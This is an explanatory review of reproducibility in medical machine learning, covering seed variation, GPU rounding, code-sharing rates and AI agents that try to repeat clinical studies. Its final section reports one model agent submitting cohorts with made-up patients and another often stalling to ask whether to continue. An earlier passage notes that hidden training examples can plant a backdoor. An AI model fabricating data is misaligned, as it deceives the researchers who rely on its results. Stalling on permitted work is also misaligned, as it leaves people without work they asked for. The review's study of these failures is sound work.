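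The order of the patients matters because most networks update their weights after each small batch, and the software shuffles patients into batches at random. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models 100 times on identical data with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the patient order. They used simulated patients, whose true risk they knew, and data from a trial of heart-attack treatments. In one simulation with 500 training patients, the larger network's accuracy barely varied between runs (73.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points). But for a person with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of its predictions across runs typically covered 13.7 percentage points.

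Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of training on different patients. That overstates the seed's effect in this case, where drawing 500 new training patients each time widened the range to 49.1 points. The effect on treatment also depends on the risk threshold doctors use. In the heart-attack data, predictions varied most for high-risk patients, and for many of them the predictions stayed well above the 7% threshold in every run.

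Setting a random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data without adding computing time. Researchers have to set a seed for every random number generator they use, including those in Python, the training library and the graphics processors. Beam and colleagues warn that if researchers set no seed, the software often silently uses the date or time instead. Researchers can also choose a method with no random steps. Miller and Blume got identical predictions for every seed using logistic regression with a standard solver, and they recommend choosing the more stable model when two are about equally accurate.

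### Software versions

A library uses a default value for any setting the researcher leaves out. Beam and colleagues point out that defaults can differ between libraries and even between versions of one library, so two researchers with the same code could reach substantially different conclusions. Defaults can also depend on the machine. According to Zhang and Chu's *Same Model, Different People* (2026), TensorFlow, a popular training library, automatically uses a less precise number format for some calculations on newer NVIDIA processors. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which TensorFlow and its main rival, PyTorch, performed differently when running the same algorithm with the same fixed seeds.

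The simplest remedy is to pin the versions by listing every dependency (a library the code needs) with its exact version number. A container goes further by packaging the code, the libraries and the surrounding system software so they run together on another computer. Semmelrock and colleagues note that containers are lighter than a copy of a whole operating system, but researchers have to fit them into their usual workflow. A container does not include the hardware, so moving it to a different graphics processor can still change the result.

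### Rounding on graphics processors

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, every sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets 1.2, and adding 100 gives 101.2, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from end to end. The resulting differences are tiny at first but accumulate during training. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) reports that tiny numerical disturbances during the training of FastSurfer, a network that analyses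 brain scans, produced patterns of variation similar to those from changing the seed.

In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a pathology model on about a million captioned images with four GPUs and found that identical settings gave different results. Their runs became repeatable after they fixed the random seeds, turned off a feature that picks the fastest algorithm for the hardware, and forced the GPU library to use deterministic algorithms, which return the same answer every time on the same machine. They blamed the GPUs, but they describe making all these changes together, so the seeds may have mattered just as much.

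According to PyTorch's guidance, as summarised in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), deterministic modes can make training repeatable on one platform and one release, but researchers should not expect bit-for-bit identical results on another type of GPU or another version. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed also gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each type of hardware has its own generator.

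Donaghy and colleagues removed these differences by writing their own versions of the basic operations, which return identical bits on all three kinds of hardware. They used these operations to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Training was about five times slower than with standard software on their full cluster and nearly seven times slower on a single machine. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained the model on roughly a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable model.

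Releasing a model's weights lets other teams skip training and its randomness, but their predictions can still differ if they run the model at a different numerical precision. Zhang and Chu had a language model with 4 billion weights predict which of 19,938 hospital stays by people with diabetes would lead to readmission within 30 days. Compared with a 64-bit reference, strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the decisions on any of three GPUs, but a compressed 8-bit version of the model changed 822, or 4.1%. The model was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.552), so the percentage could be quite different for a more accurate model.

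### The search for the best settings

Researchers also choose settings that training does not learn, such as the size of the network and how far each update moves the weights. They usually train many versions and keep the one with the best score. Afzaal and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings, and accuracy on images of lung tissue ranged from 34.9% to 78.0%. The combination that did best on colon tissue, with 91.1%, scored 56.3% on lung. Two combinations that differed only in whether training made 40 or 50 passes through the data scored 75.8% and 66.8% on the lung images. All the runs used the same seed, so it's impossible to tell how much of these gaps came from the settings and how much from luck.

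Chance can also change the outcome of the search. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, researchers split their patients using five different random seeds, and the procedure did not always select the same type of model. The AUROC ranged from 0.681 to 0.726. The choice of performance measure to optimize matters too. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* reports that models tuned for different measures often gave the same patients quite different probabilities, although most of the models still put more than 70% of patients in the same class.

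Publishing the final settings lets others train the model without repeating the search for them. Checking the search requires the full list of settings tried, the seeds and enough computing power. Beam and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate of $1 million to $3.2 million for reproducing one automated search for a language model's design, but note that most medical models are much smaller and run on fairly standard hardware. Colliot and colleagues recommend also releasing the trained weights so that others can check whether retraining gave the same model, though attackers can sometimes recover private training data from the weights.

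### How close a match to demand

Two training runs are bitwise identical if their weights match in every bit. Someone might need an exact match to prove that a model was trained on the data its developers declared. Donaghy and colleagues argue that a few undisclosed training examples can plant a hidden behaviour, and that an approximate match could miss them.

In most medical studies, a team that runs the released weights on the same test patients should get the same reported digits, such as 0.85, but the results don't need to match bit for bit. When Zhang and Chu compared 32-bit with 64-bit arithmetic for three conventional kinds of model, the scores moved by less than one millionth and no decision changed.

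A team that retrains a model on different hardware or with new seeds should expect a statistically equivalent result, meaning one that differs from the original by no more than chance would explain. The team can judge this only if the original researchers reported how much the results of their own runs varied. In *Nanopath* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a pathology model with three seeds each. The final scores had standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004, and the researchers used these runs to set a rule that only an improvement of at least 0.004 would count as reliable. Three runs give a rough but still useful estimate of a standard deviation.

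Changing the random seed sometimes has little effect. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) describes 20 scoring charts for heart-transplant patients. The researchers built the charts with three seeds while keeping the underlying models fixed, and no chart's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. The uncertainty from the limited number of patients was more than ten times larger.

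### Publishing the best seed

Suppose the researchers at the fictional hospital keep their split and settings fixed and train the intensive-care model with five seeds.

| Seed | AUROC | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.838 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 0.842 | +0.001 |
| 3 | 0.835 | −0.006 |
| 4 | 0.850 | +0.009 |
| 5 | 0.840 | −0.001 |

The mean is 0.841. To get the standard deviation, the researchers square each run's difference from the mean and add the squares, which gives 0.000128. They divide that by four, one less than the number of runs, to get 0.000032, and take the square root, which is about 0.006. They should report 0.841 ± 0.006 over five seeds. If they publish only the result from seed 4, readers will see 0.85.

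Reporting only the best run causes two problems. A second team that trains the model with a new seed will probably get about 0.84 and may think it has made a mistake. Another hospital with a slightly better method, averaging 0.845, may look worse if it reports a typical run. Both problems get worse as researchers try more seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, the best of 5 seeds will average about 0.848, the best of 20 about 0.852 and the best of 100 about 0.855, with no change to the method.

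Published studies contain similar choices. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Over five seeds, its AUROC was 0.934 ± 0.019 (range 0.916 to 0.961), and the main results table lists the highest value, 0.961. The researchers disclosed this and treated the mean as the expected performance. In *Enhancing accessibility*, a study of a model that answers questions about images of diabetic eye disease, accuracy ranged from 85.89% to 87.41% over five seeds. The researchers used the best seed for all their later experiments, so their starting model was about 1.1 percentage points above the average.

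They also wrote that setting a seed ensures that results are "stable and not artifacts of random initialization", which is a common misunderstanding. A fixed seed makes the computer repeat the same random choices, so the same run returns the same score, but a different seed could give a very different score. An extreme case is *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, whose model sorts brain scans by stage of Alzheimer's disease. With the same data and settings, three seeds gave accuracies of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.53. The seed with the lowest accuracy had the highest balanced accuracy, which gives each stage equal weight, so the best seed depended on the measure.

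Machine-learning researchers have known about the problem for years. Beam and colleagues cite a 2018 study of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) in which one set of seeds could make performance look up to twice as good as another. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a 2020 experiment in which 16 training runs of one small image network ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. These results are old and unusually extreme, so the medical studies above are a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

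Many medical papers still do not report how much performance varies between training runs. According to *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, most studies in that field also do not report whether they fixed the seeds. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* used a fixed seed for the models that outline tumours but not for the ones that predict survival, and acknowledges that nobody can reproduce its survival results exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* is based on a single run with unrecorded seeds. It reports a gain of 0.02 in Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and warns that a change of seed alone could produce a difference of that size.

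### Models that a company runs

Some medical studies use a language model that runs on a company's computers. The researchers don't have the weights, so the company can change or withdraw the model without their agreement. M4Bench, for example, tested coding agents that used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other teams can keep the patient records, tasks and scoring code, but they won't be able to repeat the GPT 5.5 runs if OpenAI withdraws the model.

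Zhang and Chu note that even while a model is still available, outsiders currently cannot verify which software, hardware or number format a hosted service uses. A company could therefore switch to a compressed version, like the one that changed 4.1% of the readmission decisions, without changing the model name researchers see. Donaghy and colleagues cite an Anthropic help page about chats in which the service switched from Fable 5 to another model. Asking for deterministic answers does not solve this either. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which language models gave varying results even with supposedly deterministic settings.

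Researchers can record the model's exact version name and the date of every request, and save every answer. Others can then check the analysis, since calculations on saved answers give the same result each time, but they can't find out what the model would have output for a new patient. That requires weights they can keep, so it helps to also run the study on an openly released model and record the number format.

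## How many medical machine-learning studies share code and data

Most medical researchers release neither the code nor the data behind their studies. In the largest recent count, about one in eight papers on clinical prediction models came with code. Other counts range from 0.1% of medical articles overall to 37% of a small group of cancer studies. The counts cover different papers and use different definitions of sharing, so they can't be used to show a trend over time.

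### Code for one in eight prediction models

In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) studied papers that cite TRIPOD, a 2015 checklist for reporting prediction models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. They found 6,658 such papers, after removing duplicates, in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, up to 11 August 2025. They excluded 1,407 that they could not retrieve through PubMed's open-access service and 1,284 that did not develop, update or test a prediction model with several inputs, which left 3,967.

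They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to decide whether each paper qualified and to find the link to the study's code if there was one. The model received the text of each paper without the figures, tables and appendices. They instructed it to ignore links to data and to outside software that the researchers had merely used. A separate program then tried to download each code repository, an online folder that holds a study's code and instructions, and checked that it contained at least one non-empty source-code file.

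To test the language model, two of the researchers read 500 randomly chosen papers. The model's decisions about which papers qualified matched theirs in 97% of cases. They noted 39 references to code, and the model returned 36 of them correctly. It gave a different link for one paper and returned nothing for two. It also flagged four papers in which the researchers had noted no code.

When the researchers rechecked these disagreements, most turned out to be the readers' mistakes. The two links the model had left out led to a web application and a public dataset, not code repositories. The link that differed was another address for the same repository. In three of the four extra papers, the readers had overlooked code in the supplementary material. On this evidence, the model did at least as well as two careful readers, although 39 references is a small sample.

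A total of 522 papers stated that their code was available, of which 447 gave a link and 75 pointed to an appendix. Of the links, 380 worked. The program could not open 38, usually because the repository was private, the address was malformed or the link led to a profile page. Two led to repositories that contained no code, and 27 led to hosting services that the program did not support.

The headline figure of 12.2% represents 482 papers, which is the total of 380 working repositories, 27 on unsupported services and 75 appendices. Sounack and colleagues did not check the last two groups but included them to avoid an undercount. The abstract describes the 12.2% as papers with code sharing statements, but according to the paper's own numbers, 13.2% had such a statement and the researchers obtained the code for 9.6%.

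Sounack and colleagues suspect that 12.2% overestimates the rate for prediction research as a whole, because people who cite a reporting checklist are probably more careful than those who do not. In their sample, the rate was highest in Finland (33.3%), Belgium (26.7%) and Israel (23.1%). Among the 71 journals with more than ten papers, it ranged from zero in 17 journals to 71.4% in *Nature Communications*.

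### Conference papers and journal papers

Wu and colleagues took a wider sample that did not depend on a checklist: 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning for health (CHIL, ML4H and MLHC) and 2,082 PubMed papers that mentioned artificial intelligence along with healthcare or health records, all from 2018 to 2024. Their software searched each text for the names of four code-hosting services, such as GitHub, and well-known public datasets, such as MIMIC. It also looked the papers up in an online catalogue of datasets. They concluded that 74% of the papers relied on private data or did not share code.

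A keyword search misclassifies some papers. Researchers may mention GitHub only because they downloaded someone else's tool there, or they may use a public dataset that is not on the search list. Wu and colleagues therefore read 30 randomly chosen papers and compared what they found with the search results.

| | Papers flagged by the search | Papers that truly qualified | Papers in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
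| Shared code | 7 (23%) | 7 (23%) | 5 |
| Used public data | 10 (33%) | 15 (50%) | 9 |

(The last column follows from the published error rates.) The search missed two papers that shared code and wrongly flagged two others, so the errors cancelled out and its estimate of the code-sharing rate was correct. For data, it missed six papers and wrongly flagged one, so it undercounted public data by a third. The sample of 30 papers is too small to correct the full results precisely, since a true rate of 50% in the sample is compatible with anything from about a third to two-thirds of all papers. But because the search undercounted public data, some of the papers counted in the 74% did not belong there.

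The 74% is also hard to reconcile with the other results, this time because it looks too low. It implies that the remaining 26%, or about 680 papers, had both public data and code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers, or at most about 416, linked to code. Even if all of those had also used public data, half of the conference papers would have needed both to reach 680. Only about a quarter of the PubMed papers mentioned a public dataset, so the share with both, as the search measured it, was probably well below 26%. The 74% is best treated as a rough figure.

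The comparison between venues is more reliable, because both sets of papers came from the same search. About 60% to 70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Conference papers also shared code much more often, although at least 58% of recent MLHC papers did not link to any. Among the topics Wu and colleagues compared, papers on electronic health records shared code the least. Papers whose authors all worked in industry used public datasets more often than papers by academics did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they classed research hospitals as academic, and hospitals have their own patients to study.

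### Reviews of one medical topic

Reviewers who cover a single medical topic usually read every paper themselves, which avoids the errors of a keyword search but limits them to a few dozen or a few hundred studies. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) covers cancer-scan models that come with some explanation of their predictions. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (2025) mostly covers models that identify patients who might benefit from discussing their wishes for future care. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment of Cervical Cancer* (Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of work on the disease.

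Two more reviews deal with cancer prediction. *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records* (Moglia, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict cancer from changes in a patient's records over time. *Open science practices need substantial improvement in prognostic model studies* (Collins, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) covers December 2022 papers on machine-learning models that predict how cancer patients will fare.

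| Review | Studies | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | 371 | 65 (17.5%), including partial code and code on request | 149 (40.2%) used only open data |
| *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* | 41 | 1 (2.4%) | 1 (2.4%) provided an open dataset |
| Vazquez and colleagues | 153 | 6 (3.9%) | 20 (13%) had freely available data |
| Moglia and colleagues | 35 | 13 (37%) | 1 (3%) used data that anyone can download |
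| Collins and colleagues | 46 | 12 (26%) had a statement about code, 2 of them "on request" | 2 (4%) shared data |

The highest rate, 37%, comes from the smallest sample, the 35 studies that Moglia and colleagues chose, and is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 54%. They also chose studies that used fairly advanced methods, and 20 of the 35 fed sequences of records into neural networks. People who publish a new method probably have more reason to release code than people who apply an old one to their own patients. This may also explain why about a quarter of 160 papers on deep learning in pathology made code public, a figure that Sounack and colleagues cite.

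The reviewers also differed on what counted as sharing code. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* counted a study if its researchers offered part of the code or promised to send it. Sounack and colleagues counted only code that was already available. Excluding the two "on request" papers lowers the share found by Collins and colleagues from 26% to at most 22%.

The data column counts both studies that used an already public dataset and studies that released a new one. Collins and colleagues looked for newly released data. Of the 46 papers they reviewed, 35 had a data-sharing statement, but in 21 of those the researchers offered data on request, and in another seven they said data sharing did not apply. The reviews also define "public" differently. Wu and colleagues counted MIMIC as public, although access to it comes with conditions. Moglia and colleagues counted restricted datasets separately.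 They found one study with freely downloadable data, 15 that used datasets others can request or buy, and six that used data open only to researchers in the same country.

### Models that other people can run

*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted shared models instead of shared code, because outsiders need the weights to test a finished model. Two radiologists examined 268 model-development studies published in five leading radiology journals in 2022. They classed a model as available if the researchers had released what an outsider would need to apply it to new patients.

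The radiologists accepted a published formula for a regression model. If the intensive-care model were a regression on ten measurements, the researchers could print it in one line of their paper. A deep-learning model, meaning a neural network with many layers, can have millions of weights. For these models, the radiologists required the weights and the code that applies them, but accepted the weights alone if the network had a standard design.

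By this definition, 107 of the 268 models (39.9%) were available. That is much higher than the rates for code, but most of the available models were regression models. Researchers made 88 of the 120 regression models (73.3%) available, but only 13 of the 113 deep-learning models (11.5%). They released training code for 25 of the deep-learning models (22.1%), so they shared the code more often than the model itself.

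One team offered its networks on request, but when Lee and colleagues asked for them, the team required an agreement that limited how outsiders could use them. Lee and colleagues therefore did not count the model, which would have raised the deep-learning figure to 12.4%. To use a shared model, outsiders must also prepare their scans in the same way as the original team. If only models whose scans were prepared with open-source software count, the figures fall to 63 of all the models (23.5%) and 11 of the deep-learning models (9.7%).

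Of the 36 studies with at least 1,000 patients or other participants, 6 made their models available, a lower share than among smaller studies. This is probably weak evidence that size itself matters, because 30 of the 36 used deep learning.

### Stated sharing and actual sharing

A statement that data or code is available may be false or out of date. In *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023) compared how often medical articles say they share data or code with how often they actually do. They combined 105 earlier studies in which researchers had checked published articles for shared data or code. These studies covered 2,121,580 articles in 31 specialties, but 1,475,401 of the articles came from a single study, and the typical study examined about 200. Only eight of the 105 studies had a low risk of bias on every point they assessed.

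They separated declared availability, where authors stated that their materials were public, from actual availability, where somebody had looked and found them. For articles published from 2016 to 2021, they estimated:

| | Declared public | Actually public |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 8% (5% to 11%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| Code | 0.3% (0% to 1%) | 0.1% (0% to 0.3%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and each estimate pools between 21 and 27 studies that were similar enough to combine. The declared and actual figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so they don't establish that exactly three in four data statements were untrue. The gap is still large, and much wider than the one Sounack and colleagues found for prediction models, where 380 of the 420 links that their program could test led to code.

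Hamilton and colleagues found very low rates of code sharing because most medical articles do not report a machine-learning model, so a rate for medicine in general is very weak evidence about medical machine learning. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research funded by the Nathan Shock Centers* (2026) found a higher but still low rate in 400 articles about ageing published from 2017 to 2022. Researchers stated that their code was public in 27 of the articles (7%), and 92% contained no statement about code.

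Hamilton and colleagues also examined studies that had requested data or code from authors. Success rates in these studies ranged from 0% to 37% for data and from 0% to 23% for code. Authors who had promised to share on request did better, with success rates of 0% to 100% for data and 0% to 43% for code. These ranges are too wide to give a typical rate, but they are a good reason not to count "available on request" as sharing. Nearly half of the papers in the review by Collins and colleagues offered to share on request.

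Hamilton and colleagues initially found 114 studies of data or code sharing eligible, and 70 of them (61%) had published their complete article-level data. The team privately obtained the data it needed for 20 of the other 44.

### The 2021 baseline and the 13% figure

The survey by McDermott and colleagues was the standard reference on this subject for several years. They read 511 papers from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019 and compared those on health with those on computer vision, language processing and general machine learning.

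| | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | about 21% | about 39% | about 48% |
| Used public data | about 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Used more than one dataset | about 23% | about 80% | about 58% |
| Reported how much results varied | about 44% | about 21% | about 32% |

Health papers did better only on the last measure, which matters for the variation between training runs. For public data, general machine-learning papers fell between health and the other two fields, at about 85%. McDermott and colleagues noted that an earlier study of artificial-intelligence papers from 2013 to 2016 had found code for only 6%. They thought the difference might come from which conferences and years were chosen.

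The widely quoted figure of 13% for health papers with code comes from a smaller version of the survey, released by McDermott and colleagues in 2019, which covered just over 100 health papers. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported its results as about 13% for health, 37% for computer vision and about half for language processing. In the larger version, the health figure was eight points higher, while the other two barely changed.

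An estimate of 13% from about 100 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, so the larger sample may have given a better estimate. The rise therefore does not show that health researchers became more open in two years. The 12.2% that Sounack and colleagues reported five years later does not show that sharing fell, because they studied mostly journal articles by medical researchers, while McDermott and colleagues studied papers from machine-learning conferences.

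### Whether sharing has increased

The best evidence on trends comes from surveys that apply one method to several years. In Sounack and colleagues' sample, 10.8% of papers published up to 2023 shared code (289 of 2,679), compared with 14.5% in 2024 (119 of 820) and 15.8% in the part of 2025 that they covered (74 of 468). The rise from 10.8% to 15.0% for the two later years combined is too large to be due to chance, though the difference between 2024 and 2025 could easily be.

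Most of the rise came from papers that cite the newer checklist, TRIPOD+AI. These papers share code far more often. Among papers that cite only the original TRIPOD, 11.8% shared code in 2025, barely above the group's 11.4% average for the whole period. Medical researchers who build conventional prediction models may therefore be sharing hardly more code than before.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar split from 2018 to 2024, when code sharing increased at the health-AI conferences but changed little in PubMed articles. Across medicine, Hamilton and colleagues found no increase over time in declared or actual code sharing. The only measure that rose was the share of articles in which authors declared that their data were public, and actual data sharing did not detectably increase.

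*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reports a "steady upward trend", based on a rise from 15.8% of 171 studies in 2017–2023 to 19% of 200 studies in 2024. With samples this small, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Each row of this table compares two rates from the same survey, so the method is the same for both and the main difference is the factor in the first column.

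| What changes | Lower rate | Higher rate | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 21% of health papers released code | 48% of language-processing papers did | McDermott and colleagues |
| Venue | Under 20% of PubMed papers on health AI linked to code | Up to 42% of recent papers at MLHC did, and the other two conferences had higher rates | Wu and colleagues |
| Year | 10.8% of prediction-model papers up to 2023 shared code | 15.8% did in 2025 | Sounack and colleagues |
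| A working link or any statement | 9.6% had a repository that the researchers could download | 13.2% had a statement that code was available | Sounack and colleagues |
| Weights or code | 11.5% of deep-learning studies in radiology released a usable model | 22.1% released training code | Lee and colleagues |

The field and the venue make the biggest difference in absolute terms. Asking for a usable model instead of training code halves the rate, and requiring a working link removes at most about a quarter of it. (The true loss is smaller, because some of the appendices and unsupported links that Sounack and colleagues left unchecked must contain code.)

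Going by the 2025 figure, a new journal article on a clinical prediction model has about a one in six chance of sharing its code. The chance is probably lower for an article that cites no reporting checklist and higher for a machine-learning conference paper. Fewer articles share both code and patient data, but no survey here measured how many do so well. Wu and colleagues came closest, but their search missed 40% of the papers that used public data.

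## What happens when other people run the shared code

Shared code usually fails when someone else runs it unchanged. In the largest test on biomedical papers, which ended in 2023, 1,203 of 15,817 code notebooks ran to the end, and 879 of those gave the same output as the original. AI agents can now repair much of the broken code, and the best usually reproduce the published number when they have the original materials. They have done much worse at rebuilding medical studies from the paper's text alone, although most of those tests used older models.

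### What a stranger finds in the repository

Suppose the researchers at the fictional hospital put their intensive-care code on GitHub, and a student at another university tries to run it. The student first needs a working link, but about 9% of the links that Sounack and colleagues tested did not open. Broken links are rarely fixed. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) found 49 missing GitHub repositories in 2021, and all 49 were still missing in 2023.

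Next the student looks for instructions. Sounack and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assess the 380 repositories that did contain code.

| Feature | Share of the 380 repositories |
|---|---|
| README file | 80.5% |
| README that explains the code's purpose and expected outputs | 52.1% |
| Code divided into organised parts | 42.4% |
| List of dependencies | 37.6% |
| Dependencies with version limits | 21.6% |
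| Data or a sample dataset | 37.1% |
| Licence | 35.3% |
| Hardware requirements | 8.4% |
| Tests | 3.9% |

A README is a text file that introduces the code. Without one, someone running the code has to guess which file to run first and what it should produce. Without limits on library versions, they will probably install the newest ones, whose default settings may differ from those in the versions the researchers used.

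Tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code returns a known answer. Only about 15 of the 380 repositories had any. Without them, a student who gets 0.79 instead of 0.85 has no quick way to check whether the code is working properly on the new computer. Of the 286 repositories whose code included random steps, 64.3% fixed the random seeds. The code in the other 102 or so will probably not return the exact published numbers, even if everything else works.

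In a sample of 35 repositories, GPT-5.2 agreed perfectly with two human reviewers about README files, licences and tests. It was less reliable on questions that required judgement, such as whether the documentation was adequate, so the 52.1% in the table is less certain than the 80.5%.

Sounack and colleagues also found hard-coded file paths when they read repositories themselves. A program that reads patient records from a folder on one researcher's laptop will stop on every other computer until somebody finds and corrects the path. Other repositories were very good, with step-by-step instructions and artificial patient records in place of the real ones. The good ones were not concentrated in the journals where authors shared code most often, so requiring authors to deposit their code may not be enough to make it usable.

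### Installing it, running it and comparing the output

Sounack and colleagues examined the code but did not run it. Samuel and Mietchen ran code from biomedical research in general, not only machine learning. They searched a free archive of biomedical articles for papers that mention GitHub and Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, explanatory text and saved output in one document. Their program downloaded 27,271 notebooks, including 22,578 in Python, and tried to rerun 15,817 of the Python notebooks. It installed the dependencies, ran the code and compared the new output with the saved output.

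The table combines the two studies. The last three rows are successive steps of one experiment, but the first three come from different papers, so multiplying all six rates together would be a mistake.

| Step | Failures | Rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link | 38 of 420 links | 9.0% | Prediction models |
| Find any code | 2 of 382 repositories | 0.5% | Prediction models |
| Find a README | 74 of 380 repositories | 19.5% | Prediction models |
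| Install the dependencies | 5,429 of 15,817 notebooks | 34.3% | Biomedical notebooks |
| Run without an error | 9,100 of 10,388 notebooks | 87.6% | Biomedical notebooks |
| Get identical output | 324 of 1,203 notebooks | 26.9% | Biomedical notebooks |

(Another 85 notebooks neither stopped with an error nor count as completed.)

Of the 15,817 notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tried to run, 7.6% ran without an error and 5.6% gave identical results. Sounack and colleagues cite 5.3% from the same study, which is the 1,203 error-free notebooks divided by all 22,578 Python notebooks, including those not tried. The 5.3% does not measure whether the results matched.

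About 72% of the errors came from a library that was missing or would not load. About 14% came from a missing file, often because the code used a hard-coded path or the authors had not uploaded the data. A person could fix many of these errors in a few minutes, and so would do better than the 7.6% rate for unattended reruns. Installation failures were harder to explain. Samuel and Mietchen found nothing wrong with the lists of dependencies and suspected a problem in the further libraries that those dependencies need.

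The rates also describe notebooks, not papers. Three-quarters of the notebooks were in repositories that held at least ten, so a few large projects heavily influence the rates. For example, the 1,684 notebooks from the journal *iScience* produced only 26 errors. "Identical" means only that the new output matched the output saved in the notebook, which may differ from the number printed in the paper.

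Samuel and Mietchen had the same trouble with their own code. Their program took five days when they first ran it in 2021 and 43 days in 2023, partly because there were more notebooks and partly because of a power failure and storage problems. They also had to update the program for libraries that had changed. The failure rates were similar in both runs.

In *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2022) assessed every full paper that one conference on the subject accepted from 2018 to 2022, reading the code repositories against a list of criteria. Most of the papers shared code, but only 22% had a repository judged repeatable, so fewer than half of the repositories passed. In computational pathology, which applies machine learning to images of tissue, most attempts to rerun a paper's code would fail at the start, because only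 about a quarter of the papers that Wagner and colleagues (2024) reviewed had public code.

### AI agents that repeat medical studies

In the M4Bench test described earlier, coding agents rebuilt single clinical definitions. Other researchers have asked agents to repeat whole medical studies. In the three tests below, the agents received patient data and a description of the study but not the original code, so the tests show whether a description is enough to work from. Johnson, Pollard and Mark did a similar test by hand.

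In *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on five well-cited studies of Alzheimer's disease that used the same American dataset. They gave the abstract and methods section of each study to a team of agents with roles such as planner, engineer and critic. The researchers then checked 35 findings from the abstracts. On average, the agents reproduced 53.2% of a study's findings. The pooled figure is higher, at 25 of 35 (71%), because the agents tended to do better on studies with more findings.

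The standard for a match was lenient for some findings. A percentage had to be within one point of the original, but a yes-or-no finding only had to have the same answer. One study reported that 71.6% of White participants and 57.9% of Black participants met certain criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%, so both percentages counted as failures, but the claim that White participants were more likely to meet the criteria counted as a success.

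The agents' code failed in 26 of 55 attempts, often because an agent had used the wrong column name, but the agents corrected it every time. They more often went wrong on the statistics, for example by leaving out adjustments for age, sex and education. Two of the papers referred readers to earlier publications for their methods, and the agents did not have those. The researchers first judged that the agents had matched no study's statistical methods exactly, but a revised version, Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2026), counts one exact match among the five.

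Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, built a much larger test, RWE-bench, from 162 published studies of patients in MIMIC-IV. An agent receives a study's methods, with any results removed, and has to select the patients, run the analysis and answer questions about the findings. It succeeds only if all its answers on the main findings match the paper on the direction of the effect and whether it is statistically significant, though the numbers can differ. For example, if a paper reports that a drug cut the risk of death to 0.80 of what it would have been, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.92, an agent that got 0.90 with an interval of 0.82 to 0.99 would agree. An agent that got 0.90 with an interval of 0.79 to 1.03 would not, because that interval includes 1, which means no effect.

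The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the studies. Anthropic has replaced that 2025 model several times since. Success also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of the studies with one set of tools and on 1.2% with another, where it often stopped after its first answer with a question about whether to continue.

Ambiguous selection rules caused some of the failures. One paper excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and the models differed on whether to exclude people who had only a history of breast cancer. The weakest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, submitted 27 cohorts that included made-up patients. Li and colleagues scored the models against the published results, so a low score can reflect badly described studies as well as weak agents.

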